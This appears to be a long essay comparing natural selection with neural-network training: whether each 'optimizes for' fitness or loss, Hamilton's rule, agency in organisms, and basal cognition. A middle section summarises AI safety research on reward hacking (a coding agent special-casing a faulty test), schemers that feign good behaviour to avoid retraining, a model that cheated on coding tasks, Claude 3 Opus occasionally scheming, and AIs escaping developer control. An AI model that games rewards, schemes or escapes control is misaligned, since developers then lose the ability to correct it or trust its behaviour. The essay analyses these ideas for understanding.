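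Biologists still disagree about whether Fisher isolated the effect of selection. Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher's division as sound and simple but badly explained. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, sides with the sceptics. Selection changes how common genes are, which can change the effect each gene has on fitness, and Fisher's method assigns this second change to the environment. One reply is that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, but Birch answers that when fitness depends on which genes are common, selection cannot act without changing the environment in Fisher's sense. Birch's answer seems right, and it matters to whether selection has a goal, because a process that aimed at high fitness should be judged by the fitness it produces.

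### How selection can lower average fitness

Suppose animals meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects, as its parent did. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none.

If *p* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator has 3*p* offspring on average and a defector has 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The defector is always ahead, by 1 + *p*. The average over everyone is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls as cooperators become rarer:

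| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's offspring | Defector's offspring | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | – | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |

A single defector born among cooperators is therefore enough to start a decline from 3 to 1, with selection as its only cause.

Fisher's theorem holds even when mean fitness falls. In a population of half cooperators and half defectors, the variance in fitness is 0.5625 and the mean is 2.25, so selection's part of the change in mean fitness is +0.25. Cooperators make up a third of the next generation. If each type still had its old fitness, the mean would be 2.5. But there are now fewer cooperators to exploit, so the actual mean falls to about 1.89.

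Mean fitness can also fall when each combination of genes has a fixed fitness. Birch cites a two-gene model that Patrick Moran published in 1964. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm an offspring that inherits it with different genes. In other models, evolution settles at a point where fitness is at a minimum.

In 1932 the biologist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing a hill whose height was mean fitness. Populations do climb in some simple models, such as those with one gene, random mating and fixed differences in survival. Even then, according to *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, the population doesn't usually take the steepest route, and likening selection to goal-directed choice is misleading.

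Experiments also cast doubt on the idea of a single hill. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes about 600 yeast populations that evolved for 1,000 generations in a sugary medium. In one population, new types repeatedly replaced old ones, yet yeast from generation 1,000 lost in direct competition with its ancestor. Beating the previous winner didn't guarantee beating the one before it, as in rock-paper-scissors.

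This may be common. If strain A has a 10% advantage over C, and B has a 4% advantage over C, we would expect A to have a 6% advantage over B. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that several combinations of strains clearly depart from such predictions, typically by around 20%. A strain's fitness then can't be a fixed height on a hill, because it depends on which strains it competes against.

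### A loss fixed in advance

In supervised training, developers choose the loss and the training examples before the first step. Anyone can then calculate the loss for any set of weights, including weights the network will never have, and that loss stays the same throughout the run. A cooperator's fitness, by contrast, depends on the population it is in, and is 3 in one population and 0.3 in another.

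Gradient descent can raise even a fixed loss if its steps are too large. The network in the earlier example computes *w* × 2 and should output 6. If we start at *w* = 1 and subtract 0.3 of the slope instead of 0.05, *w* jumps to 5.8 and the loss rises from 16 to about 31. This is a failure by the same loss function we started with, and a smaller step would correct it. The cooperators' average, by contrast, falls however slowly selection replaces them.

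The contrast is weaker in practice, because developers usually calculate each step from a small batch of examples. Suppose a network outputs *w*, and the right answer is 2 in one example and 4 in another. The best compromise is *w* = 3, where the average squared error is 1. If the next batch contains only the first example, a step of 0.1 times the slope moves *w* to 2.8. The loss on that batch falls from 1 to 0.64, but the average over both examples rises to 1.04. This resembles Price's picture, with each step improving the fit to conditions that have already passed. However, batches drawn at random from the same examples pull *w* back towards 3 in the long run.

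When a network is trained with a reward model, the standard for scoring its answers can change during training. Suppose people prefer detailed answers, so the reward model gives long answers high scores, and the network learns to pad. The developers then collect new rankings, in which people mark the padding down, and retrain the reward model. A padded answer now gets a lower score than it did before. The standard changed because of what the network learned, much as the spread of defectors changed the advantage of defecting.

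In *self-play*, a network learns a game by playing against copies of itself. It keeps winning about half its games even as it improves, because its opponents improve equally. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, it might also learn to beat its latest opponents but lose to older ones, as partly happened with the yeast. The developers can check for real progress by keeping old copies as opponents, which is also how the researchers detected the problem in the yeast.

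Training can reproduce the decline of the cooperators. Suppose two networks play for the same payoffs, and each is trained to raise only its own average reward. If the other network cooperates with probability *q*, the slope of a network's reward with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −(1 + *q*). This is always negative, so gradient steps make both networks cooperate less. If they start out almost always cooperating, each one's average reward falls from nearly 3 towards 1, even though every step correctly followed the slope of its own reward.

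### Nagel's criteria again

McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, argues that many evolutionary trends are goal-directed, a view most biologists reject. He thinks a lineage's ecology acts as an outside field that guides its evolution, as the Earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle. Different lineages have repeatedly evolved flight and vision from different starting points, which he counts as persistence and plasticity. He doesn't think these results are intended or inevitable, and he excludes trends that come only from mathematical or geometrical limits.

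His theory also requires the field to stay stable for much longer than the thing inside it takes to change. A cold climate can meet this requirement for mammals evolving thicker fur, but the cooperators' situation doesn't, because the population itself makes up much of the ecology that determines who does well.

If we ignore that requirement and use only Nagel's two main criteria, the cooperators' population would count as having universal defection as its goal, even though universal defection has the lowest average fitness. The population reaches that state from any mixture that includes defectors, and if somebody adds cooperators, they die out again.

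McShea accepts that the marble in the bowl passes the same two tests. The Brussels research centre CLEA, announcing a talk by him, notes that under his theory even a charged particle in an electric field is somewhat goal-directed. Because the theory counts such simple systems, the claim that evolution is goal-directed is much less surprising than it sounds.

A training run is even more like the marble. Gradient descent moves the weights down a slope, often with momentum, and returns them to a low point if somebody disturbs them. It meets Nagel's orthogonality requirement, because a computer can calculate the slope without changing the weights, but a mass on a spring meets that requirement too.

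Bedau's requirement that goal-directed behaviour be good for something separates the two processes better. Developers run the training because they want what a low loss brings. Nobody runs natural selection in the wild, and when defectors spread, every animal ends up worse off. But this makes the training run a tool for its developers' goal, as a thermostat is for its user's, and doesn't give it a goal of its own.

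### Minimizing a quantity without being an agent

Beni and Friston explain why being able to describe a process as minimizing something doesn't make it an agent. Their quantity is *variational free energy*, which isn't energy in the ordinary sense. It is the sum of two numbers:

- the *surprisal* of an observation, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gave it; and
- a measure of the gap between the system's estimate of the observation's hidden causes and the best estimate the model allows.

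An animal that is too hot can lower this quantity by correcting its estimate or by moving into the shade. The same mathematics can also describe a cup of tea cooling to room temperature, and evolution fitting organisms to their surroundings. Beni and Friston attribute a basic kind of goal-directedness to the tea, but not agency. How fast the tea cools depends on how much hotter than the room it is now, whereas a person who adds cold milk has compared what would happen with and without it. Evolution is like the tea in this respect, because selection works on present differences and doesn't compare possible futures.

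By this test, a training run belongs with the tea too. The usual loss in pretraining is itself a surprisal, but each step depends only on the current weights, the current batch and sometimes a record of earlier gradients. Gradient descent doesn't choose a step by comparing where different steps would lead. A network it produces might choose that way, which is another reason to distinguish the training process from the network.

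*Teleosemantics and the free energy principle* (Mann and Pain, 2022) argues that systems that minimize free energy have proper functions in Millikan's sense. Even if natural selection or a training run had such a function, it wouldn't have to be an agent, since a heart has a function without being one. The paper is also about systems such as a bacterium, which keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, whereas a drop of ink disperses. Neither evolution nor a training run is much like a bacterium in this respect.

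Training code can get a proper function more simply. Developers copied AdamW from project to project because it had lowered losses, so lowering losses is its function by Millikan's definition. Natural selection isn't a copy of earlier, successful instances of natural selection, so it has no function of this kind.

### What "optimizes for" can mean

The claim that evolution optimizes for fitness is safest when it means only that, at any given time, competing variants that leave more descendants than average become more common. That is true almost by definition. The stronger claim that selection raises a population's mean fitness is true only under certain conditions. Birch recommends looking for principles that hold conditionally, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. A biologist could do this for thick fur in a cold climate without assuming that evolution aimed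 to keep animals warm.

"Training optimizes for the loss" is better founded, at least for supervised training. The loss is defined independently of the run, its value for given weights doesn't depend on which other networks exist, and people chose the training procedure because it lowers the loss. The finished network still need not want a low loss, just as the CoinRun agent did not want the coin. With self-play or a reward model that people keep revising, the phrase is almost as incomplete as the one about fitness, because we also need to specify which opponents the network was learning to beat or which version of the reward model was scoring it.

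## Organisms as fitness maximizers and the comparison with trained networks

Female rats kill malformed offspring, and biologists sometimes explain this by saying that the mother knows the pup won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. They mean that mothers who behaved this way left more descendants, presumably because they saved their milk for pups that could live. They aren't claiming that the rat has these thoughts. Okasha uses this example to illustrate *agential thinking*, the practice of treating an evolved organism as if it were an agent pursuing a goal, usually survival and reproduction, or maximizing fitness.

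Selection can lower a population's average fitness, as it did when defectors replaced cooperators, but this doesn't invalidate agential thinking. Each defector had more offspring than a cooperator would have had in its place, so an animal might behave as if it were maximizing something even while its population's average fitness falls.

### The organism or natural selection as the agent

A biologist who calls spines a cactus's strategy for surviving herbivores treats the organism as an agent. Others write as if natural selection were the agent and had picked the best design for a cactus. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks treating organisms as agents is well grounded, while treating natural selection as an agent often leads to confusion.

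Even when the organism is the agent, its "goal" in this sense is only the function of its behaviour. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might say the workers want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for this to be literally true. Describing the bees this way explains why the behaviour evolved, but not what happens inside a bee when it eats an egg.

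We can state the function of egg-eating without mentioning what bees want. Okasha thinks that describing bees as wanting something still adds something, because it attributes a goal to the whole animal rather than a function to one trait. Treating the animal as an agent implies that its traits all serve the same end, and this can be false.

### Hamilton's rule

Most honeybee workers have no offspring, so it isn't obvious what they could be maximizing. The biologist William Hamilton suggested an answer in 1964. A gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives, because relatives are likely to carry copies of it. Selection favours helping when

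*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures genetic similarity. It is 0 between random members of a population, 1/8 between cousins, 1/4 between half-siblings, 1/2 between full siblings and 1 between clones.

Suppose a bird can give up one chick of its own so that a relative can raise three more. If the relative is a full sibling, relatedness times benefit (*rb*) is 1.5, which is more than the one chick given up, so selection favours helping. For a half-sibling *rb* is 0.75, and for a cousin 0.375, so selection opposes helping either.

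Hamilton's rule also applies to machines that evolve. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten small robots that foraged for tokens. A small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it to the right place, while a large token needed at least two robots but earned a point for every robot in the group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to cooperate on the large ones even though this lowered their own scores. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) also reports that altruism in simulated robots depended on relatedness, costs and benefits.

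Hamilton used the name *inclusive fitness* for the quantity that animals should seem to maximize. To calculate it, we start with the number of offspring an animal would have had without its neighbours' help or harm, then add or subtract the effects of its own actions, weighting those on others by relatedness. If a bird would have had four chicks, gives up one, and so lets its sister raise three more, its inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. If a neighbour's help lets the bird raise two extra chicks, they count towards the neighbour's total, not the bird's, so that we don't count the same chicks twice.

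Biologists still disagree about how much of the help an animal receives should be left out of its inclusive fitness. Fromhage and Jennions imagined a species in which one member of each pair must help for the other to raise two young. They argued that the breeder's inclusive fitness is 0, because its young all depend on help, while the helper's is 2*r*, so inclusive fitness would wrongly favour helping over breeding. They proposed adding the help an animal receives back into its total. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) replies that this misreads Hamilton. It argues that we should leave out only the effects of neighbours who depart from the population's average behaviour, so the help that every breeder can expect still counts.

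### Grafen's attempt at a proof

Many field biologists simply assume that animals act as if they were maximizing fitness. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, tries to justify the assumption by connecting two pieces of mathematics. One is the Price equation, which describes how gene frequencies change. The other is an *optimization programme*:

choose *φ* from *Φ* so as to maximize *f*(*φ*).

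Here *Φ* is the set of phenotypes (bodily and behavioural traits) that an animal could have, and *f* is fitness. Writing the problem down doesn't imply that any animal solves it.

This also explains why cases in which a population's average fitness falls don't change Grafen's view. When biologists call an animal well designed, they are talking about the individual, which can have longer legs or a different way of choosing mates but can't have a different set of gene frequencies for its whole population.

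Grafen proves several links between changes in gene frequency and the optimality of phenotypes. If every animal has the best available phenotype, selection won't change any gene's frequency, and no alternative phenotype would spread if introduced. If all animals fall equally short of the best, selection still won't change any gene's frequency, but a better phenotype would spread if introduced. If some animals do better than others, the genes of those that do better become more common. Conversely, if selection isn't changing any gene's frequency and no alternative phenotype would spread, every animal must have the best available phenotype. Grafen had already published a version in 2006 that covers social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximize.

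The main criticism is that these conditions don't describe where populations settle. The gene variant behind sickle-cell disease protects people with one copy against malaria but makes people with two copies ill. Suppose fitness is 0.9 with no copies of the variant, 1 with one and 0.2 with two. The population settles when one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle-cell variant. Selection then keeps about 79% of people with no copies, 20% with one and 1% with two, so only a fifth have the fittest phenotype.

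Conversely, if everybody had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best phenotype and Grafen's conditions would hold. But a quarter of the next generation would have no copies and a quarter would have two. A new mutation might eventually protect people without making anyone ill, but the proof doesn't guarantee that one will arise.

Another difficulty arises when the effects of helping don't add up. If two hunters together catch more than twice as much as one, it is unclear how much of the extra meat to credit to each. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept Birch's verdict that inclusive fitness may not be well defined in a fully general model. They defend it as an approximation because it depends on what the animal does, whereas its total number of offspring also depends on its partners' genes, which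 it can't change. That seems a good reason to keep using inclusive fitness, but relying on an approximation makes agential thinking a useful method rather than a proven result.

### Traits that serve different ends

Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, the organism's fitness. *Selfish genetic elements*, genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the organism, break this unity.

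In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with "sperm killer" genes, which leave them with no sperm carrying a Y. Suppose a normal male fathers 100 offspring, half of them daughters with his X. A male with the sperm killer genes might father only 80, but all would be daughters with his X. He would pass on 80 copies of the chromosome instead of 50, despite having 20 fewer offspring. Losing half his sperm doesn't benefit the fly, even though other traits, such as his courtship, do help him reproduce.

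Parasites can have the same effect. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, but unlike the rat's behavior, the killing couldn't be explained by what the animal was trying to achieve.

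Such conflict is usually limited. Levin and Grafen describe a "parliament of the genes" that tends to suppress genes that spread at the organism's expense, because most genes gain when the whole organism does well. Wilson, however, doubts that agency strictly requires unity, since people have conflicting desires and we still treat them as agents. Some plants carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile, and Wilson suggests saying that the plant *tolerates* this. He is right that unity comes in degrees, but "tolerates" doesn't explain why the sterility spread. It spread because plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds and not pollen.

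### One loss for every weight

Genes in one body can conflict because they don't all reach the next generation by the same route. A network's weights are all copied together, and gradient descent changes each one according to the slope of the same loss. No weight can spread as the sperm-killing gene did, by displacing others while the whole network does worse. In this respect, training on one loss produces more unity than sexual reproduction does.

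Training still does not always select a network's circuits by a single standard. A circuit that pretraining favoured for predicting text may survive into a later stage that rewards something else. A single reward can also combine several standards. If it adds a score for passing tests to a score from a reward model, different circuits may serve the two scores and conflict on an unfamiliar task.

Parts of an AI system outside its weights can spread in their own ways. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider a memory store that every copy of a model can read and change. A note that leads models to write it again can spread through the store whether or not it helps with their tasks. Such a note would be more like the parasitic fluke than one of the ant's own genes.

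Even complete unity would justify only the kind of claim we make about the rat. We could say that a network "wants" a low loss, meaning that training favoured its parts because they lowered the loss. That would not imply that anything inside the network represents a low loss as a goal.

### From taste buds to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* describes the same gap in humans. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. In rich countries calories are now plentiful and often harmful, but people's taste buds haven't changed, and ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds maximized fitness, a person short of vitamins but not of calories would find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

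The slogan in Yudkowsky's title comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They explained that selection can only spread traits that worked for earlier individuals, so it can't respond to one individual in one situation.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the term *mesa-optimizers* for trained systems that themselves search for whatever scores well on some objective. *Willpower, Human and Machine* illustrates the idea with hunger. Selection gave animals hunger, and they work out how to satisfy it. A person might do so by opening a fridge and eating Swiss cheese, a behaviour that selection never specified. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training, partly because a simpler objective may be easier to represent and follow. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have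 to work out why a stubbed toe was bad for those genes, but a child who feels pain doesn't need to.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drew a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' summary of the book gives their claim as "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what kept them healthy became a large one when technology gave us Oreos and Doritos. He expects that the helpfulness of today's AI probably won't last either. The comparison relies on four claims:

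1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' traits for their effects on fitness.
2. Humans mostly pursue other things, and many use contraception.
3. Training shapes a network's goals much as natural selection shaped ours.
4. A trained network will therefore probably pursue something other than its training objective, and the difference will matter more as it gains new abilities.

### Pope's objection

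Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed the third claim in 2023. He argued that natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, by changing genomes. Genomes build brains with certain learning rules and rewards, and people's values then form as their brains learn. Gradient descent changes a network's weights, which correspond to the connections in a brain rather than to genes. A training run is therefore more like a person's lifetime of learning than like the evolution of a species.

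A rough calculation supports his claim. The human genome has about three billion bases, each storing up to two bits, and the brain is commonly estimated to have 100 trillion synapses. That is more than 16,000 synapses per bit, so the genome can't set each one individually.

Pope's version of the ice cream story is less alarming. In it, a child learns to want ice cream by tasting some and having her brain's reward system respond. She ends up liking what the process that shaped her values rewarded. From the standpoint of fitness, the mistake was in what her brain rewards. The corresponding mistake in AI would be a badly chosen reward, which developers can inspect and change.

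One reply is that learning within a lifetime also has surprising results. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to value sharing, praise, or looking generous when her parents are watching. Few people want the activity of their reward system for its own sake. Steven Byrnes criticised the comparison with evolution on similar grounds in 2021, but he still thinks that giving a brain-like AI the right goals is a hard, unsolved problem.

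Yudkowsky and Soares make another reply in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for their book. They describe evolution as just one example of how things can go wrong, and expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology. They still compare developers to natural selection rather than to engineers, because developers reward behaviour without knowing what structures produce it. This is a fair description of training, but if the complications don't depend on the parallel with biology, the parallel isn't evidence for them.

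Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has suggested that selective breeding is a closer comparison to training than natural selection is. Breeders who want friendly dogs watch the puppies and change which ones they breed if some start to bite, whereas nobody checked that early humans still wanted descendants. Developers watch their models as breeders do, although they can correct only the problems they notice.

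### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's model predicts an AI's motivations without assuming that training resembles evolution in detail. The model describes *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern is a *motivation* if it favours whatever actions the AI expects to lead to a certain outcome. To predict whether training will strengthen a motivation, we ask how an AI with that motivation would act during training, and whether those actions would cause the motivation to keep influencing the AI after its release.

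Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for the number of tests its program passes, and one of the ten tests is faulty, so a correct program fails it. An agent that wants to write a correct program passes nine tests, while an agent that wants reward adds a special case for the faulty test and passes all ten. Whenever the reward is flawed in this way, training favours wanting reward over the motivation the developers intended.

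Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of AI that could earn the highest reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* want the reward itself, or something closely tied to keeping their influence.
- *Schemers* want something that influence would later help them get, such as a world full of paperclips, and earn reward as a means to it.
- *Kludges* have a collection of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, which together earn as much reward.

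A reward-seeking model, a schemer and a kludge may behave identically in training. After release, a schemer may try to gain power, while a kludge may keep doing much what it did before. Developers could offer a model a credible, high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model should accept, but a schemer should refuse because it expects the developers to retrain any model that accepts. Refusal alone therefore doesn't show that a model has the goals its developers intended.

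In these terms, most people are kludges and hardly anyone is a fitness-seeker. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up, lists motivations such as status, curiosity and wanting children, which vary between people and lead to different lives. But selection could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about reinforcement learning, so they could come to have reward itself as a goal.

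Varied training also makes kludges less likely. On a new kind of task, a narrow habit may not help a model, while a general desire for reward still leads it to the best action. However, developers may use only a few types of reward, and then one habit for each would be enough.

To predict which motivation training will produce, we need to know how likely each one was before training began to favour some over others, as well as how much reward each earns. The calculation is similar to updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the intended motivation starts with a probability of 80%, a kludge with 15% and reward-seeking with 5%, and training favours the last two by a factor of four. The weights become 80, 60 and 20, which gives probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The intended motivation is still the most likely, although it earns the least reward.

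Pretraining has a large effect on these starting probabilities. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a model's motivations may come more from the character than from the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain ways of cheating, so training can't strengthen those behaviors.

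Some evidence suggests that models can have mixed motivations. Anthropic researchers produced an experimental model that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation, as a model with a patchwork of motivations might. An older model, Claude 3 Opus, rarely schemed, but when it did, it acted to protect animal welfare in some situations and its own harmlessness in others.

The follow-up concedes that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection on what it wants, which may turn out to be the main cause of its motivations. The model also omits culture, which explains much of what humans want and could matter more for AIs as they gain better memory and communicate more. The model is probably most useful for systems whose goals still come mainly from training.

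### Which premises survive

The human case shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that pursue another. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' traits for their effects on fitness, with exceptions such as sperm-killing genes, yet most people don't have fitness as a goal. Jacob Cannell objects that selection succeeded anyway, since there are now more than eight billion of us, but the number of descendants people have had doesn't show what they want. We no longer need the human case to show that the same can happen in networks, because agents trained to collect the coin in the game CoinRun ran past it when it was moved.

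The claim that training shapes goals as natural selection did is much weaker. Pope is right about what gradient descent changes, and developers can revise a reward when they dislike its results. But both processes favour certain behaviour without determining which goal produces it.

A trained network may therefore pursue something other than its training objective, but we can't infer from the human case that it probably will. Whether it does depends on the reward, the variety of the training and the motivations that pretraining made likely. Soares's point about new abilities is sound as a warning, since two goals that lead to the same actions in training can lead to different ones when the network has more options.

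How much harm follows also depends on the goal. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that natural selection made humans care a lot about food, yet hunger is now fairly cheap to satisfy. An AI could likewise have an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy. Such a preference would be dangerous if the AI's best way to satisfy it were to escape its developers' control.

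## Agency in cells, tissues and whole organisms

When a biologist says that a mother rat doesn't want to waste milk on a malformed pup, they are explaining why the behaviour evolved. Some biologists now go further and hold that cells, tissues and whole organisms pursue goals here and now, even without brains. They call the problem-solving involved *basal cognition*. The best known of these biologists is Michael Levin of Tufts University, whose group carried out several of the main experiments.

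### Bacteria swimming towards sugar

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles, which points it in a new and nearly random direction. It is so short that the concentration of sugar is almost the same at both ends of its body. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly mixed swimming bacteria into a solution with a higher or lower concentration of an attractive chemical, spread evenly so that there was no gradient to follow. The bacteria stopped tumbling when the concentration rose and tumbled almost constantly when it fell, but in both cases they later returned to normal. A bacterium must therefore compare the present concentration with that of a few moments ago, which is recorded by chemical changes to its receptors.

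Runs up the gradient therefore last longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bacterium in a narrow channel swims 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last an average of 1.5 seconds upward and 1 second downward. On average, it gains 30 micrometres on an upward run and loses 20 on a downward one. If the two are equally common, it climbs 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds without steering.

This gives the bacterium plasticity and a little persistence, but its goal is more of whatever its receptors detect, which isn't always food. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose swam towards it anyway, and that *E. coli* ignored some substances it could feed on. As with the plankton, the behaviour's goal differs from its function, which is getting food. The bacterium keeps going for longer while conditions are improving, but it has no inner state that specifies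 a concentration to reach. So either some goals need no inner representation, or bacteria don't have goals in the sense that Okasha thought most promising.

### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Flatworms are a better place to look for a stored goal because a piece of one can rebuild the whole animal and then stop growing. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues studied the lasting effects of a treatment that makes worms regrow two heads.

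Researchers cut off the heads and tails of genetically identical worms and kept the middle pieces for about three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. Three weeks after the cut, about 25% of the pieces had grown two heads and 72% looked normal. When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, weeks after the octanol had washed out, 23% of 155 grew two heads, so the treatment had affected some worms without changing their appearance.

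The normal-looking worms had ordinary tails, the usual activity in the head and tail genes that the team checked, and the usual distribution of dividing cells. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the tails of those that later grew two heads had an electrical state like that of a head. The dye reached only the outer layers of cells, so it did not map the whole body.

The most important evidence came from changing the voltage. The team cut worms that already had two heads and treated them with a drug that makes the inside of cells more negative. Of 102 worms, 34% grew back with one head, and those worms kept growing back with one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. All the untreated two-headed worms grew two heads again. The electrical state therefore helps cause the body plan.

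These experiments could be said to have rewritten the goal of the two-headed worms, which regrew two heads every time. That description fits the normal-looking worms less well, since about a quarter grew two heads and the rest grew one. Even two pieces from neighbouring parts of the same worm could turn out differently. Durant and colleagues model the hidden condition in the normal-looking worms as the breakdown of a signal that usually guides regrowth. On that model, these worms have lost a definite target without gaining a new one.

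The electrical state also differs from a thermostat's setting. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps heating a cold room, but a one-headed worm with a head-like voltage in its tail doesn't grow a second head until somebody cuts it. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes a closer parallel, in which octanol made flatworms of one species regrow heads shaped like those of other species. Within several weeks, the worms reshaped these heads into the usual form for their own species without being cut again.

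### Tadpoles that correct their faces

*Study shows developing organisms can identify and fix abnormalities* (2012), a news release from Tufts, describes an experiment by Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin on the frog *Xenopus*. They injected RNA into one cell of two-cell embryos, which deformed one side of the face, and tracked 32 landmarks on the growing tadpoles. In one animal, the right side of the jaw was misshapen and the right eye was out of place in the first weeks. After more than four months, the jaw had its usual U shape and the right eye had moved level with the left. Jaws and gill arches generally recovered best, while eyes and noses varied.

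In normal development these organs move only slightly, so the deformed tadpoles could not have been repeating a fixed set of movements. They were more like the grid agent that found a new route after being moved than the one that continued its list of moves. The team suggested that each organ measures its distance and angle from a reference point, perhaps the brain, but they had not found the signals.

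More recent work shows that the correction is limited. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared deformities caused by two drugs. Those from thioridazine largely disappeared, though parts of the lower jaw remained slightly abnormal. Those from ivermectin persisted or grew worse, and one measure of the lower jaw worsened in every tadpole. Another piece of cartilage was about equally far from normal in both groups at first but recovered only in the thioridazine group.

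Recovery therefore depends on more than the size of the error. Ivermectin may have damaged whatever makes the correction. Jones and colleagues found that genes involved in remodelling tissue were more active in the tadpoles that recovered, and that the two groups had different patterns of nerves. The failure to recover counts against describing the tadpole as an all-purpose problem-solver that recognises and corrects any abnormal face. It doesn't refute the claim that the face develops towards a goal, since every goal-directed system fails outside some range.

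Newts can reach the same end by different means. *Bioelectric networks* describes the tubes in their kidneys, which normally consist of several cells side by side. If the cells are unusually large, fewer of them form a tube of the usual size. If they are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to make the tube.

### Ranking systems by the size of their goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) proposes defining an individual by its ability to pursue goals at a certain scale. The boundary of a self encloses the region of space and time that it can measure and try to affect. For a bacterium, this region spans a few micrometres and a few seconds. A dog's region is larger, but a dog can't try to affect what will happen in the next town next month. A person can work for something that will happen on another continent after her death.

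On this view, parts that share information can pursue larger goals. Cells connected by gap junctions respond to one another's electrical states, and together they can correct an error that none of them could detect alone, such as an eye in the wrong place. Levin explains cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell that loses electrical contact with its neighbours returns to the small goals of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

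*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* adds that every known mind consists of parts, and that in living things these parts are agents too. The whole can still have memories and goals that none of the parts has. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the cells in its paw touch the lever and the cells in its gut receive the food, but only the rat as a whole connects the two.

Levin's ranking usefully separates how far a system's goals extend from whether the system thinks. But the extent of a system's goals is a poor measure of its sophistication. The controller of a city's heating network can keep thousands of buildings at a set temperature for decades. Its goal is far larger in space and time than a bacterium's, yet the controller might work by the same simple rule as a bedroom thermostat. The ranking therefore also needs to measure how many kinds of obstacle a system can overcome.

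Levin partly fills this gap with another scale, which orders systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. The drug that restored one-headed regrowth worked more like a new setting than new parts, since it did not change the worm's genes.

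### Sorting algorithms as simple tissues

In 2023 Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin looked for the same abilities in sorting programs, which are much simpler than a cell. An ordinary sorting program has one controller, which compares the numbers in a list and moves them into order. In theirs, each number followed its own rule, such as "swap places with the neighbour on your right if it is smaller". They meant the list to model a tissue in which each cell has to find its place between head and tail.

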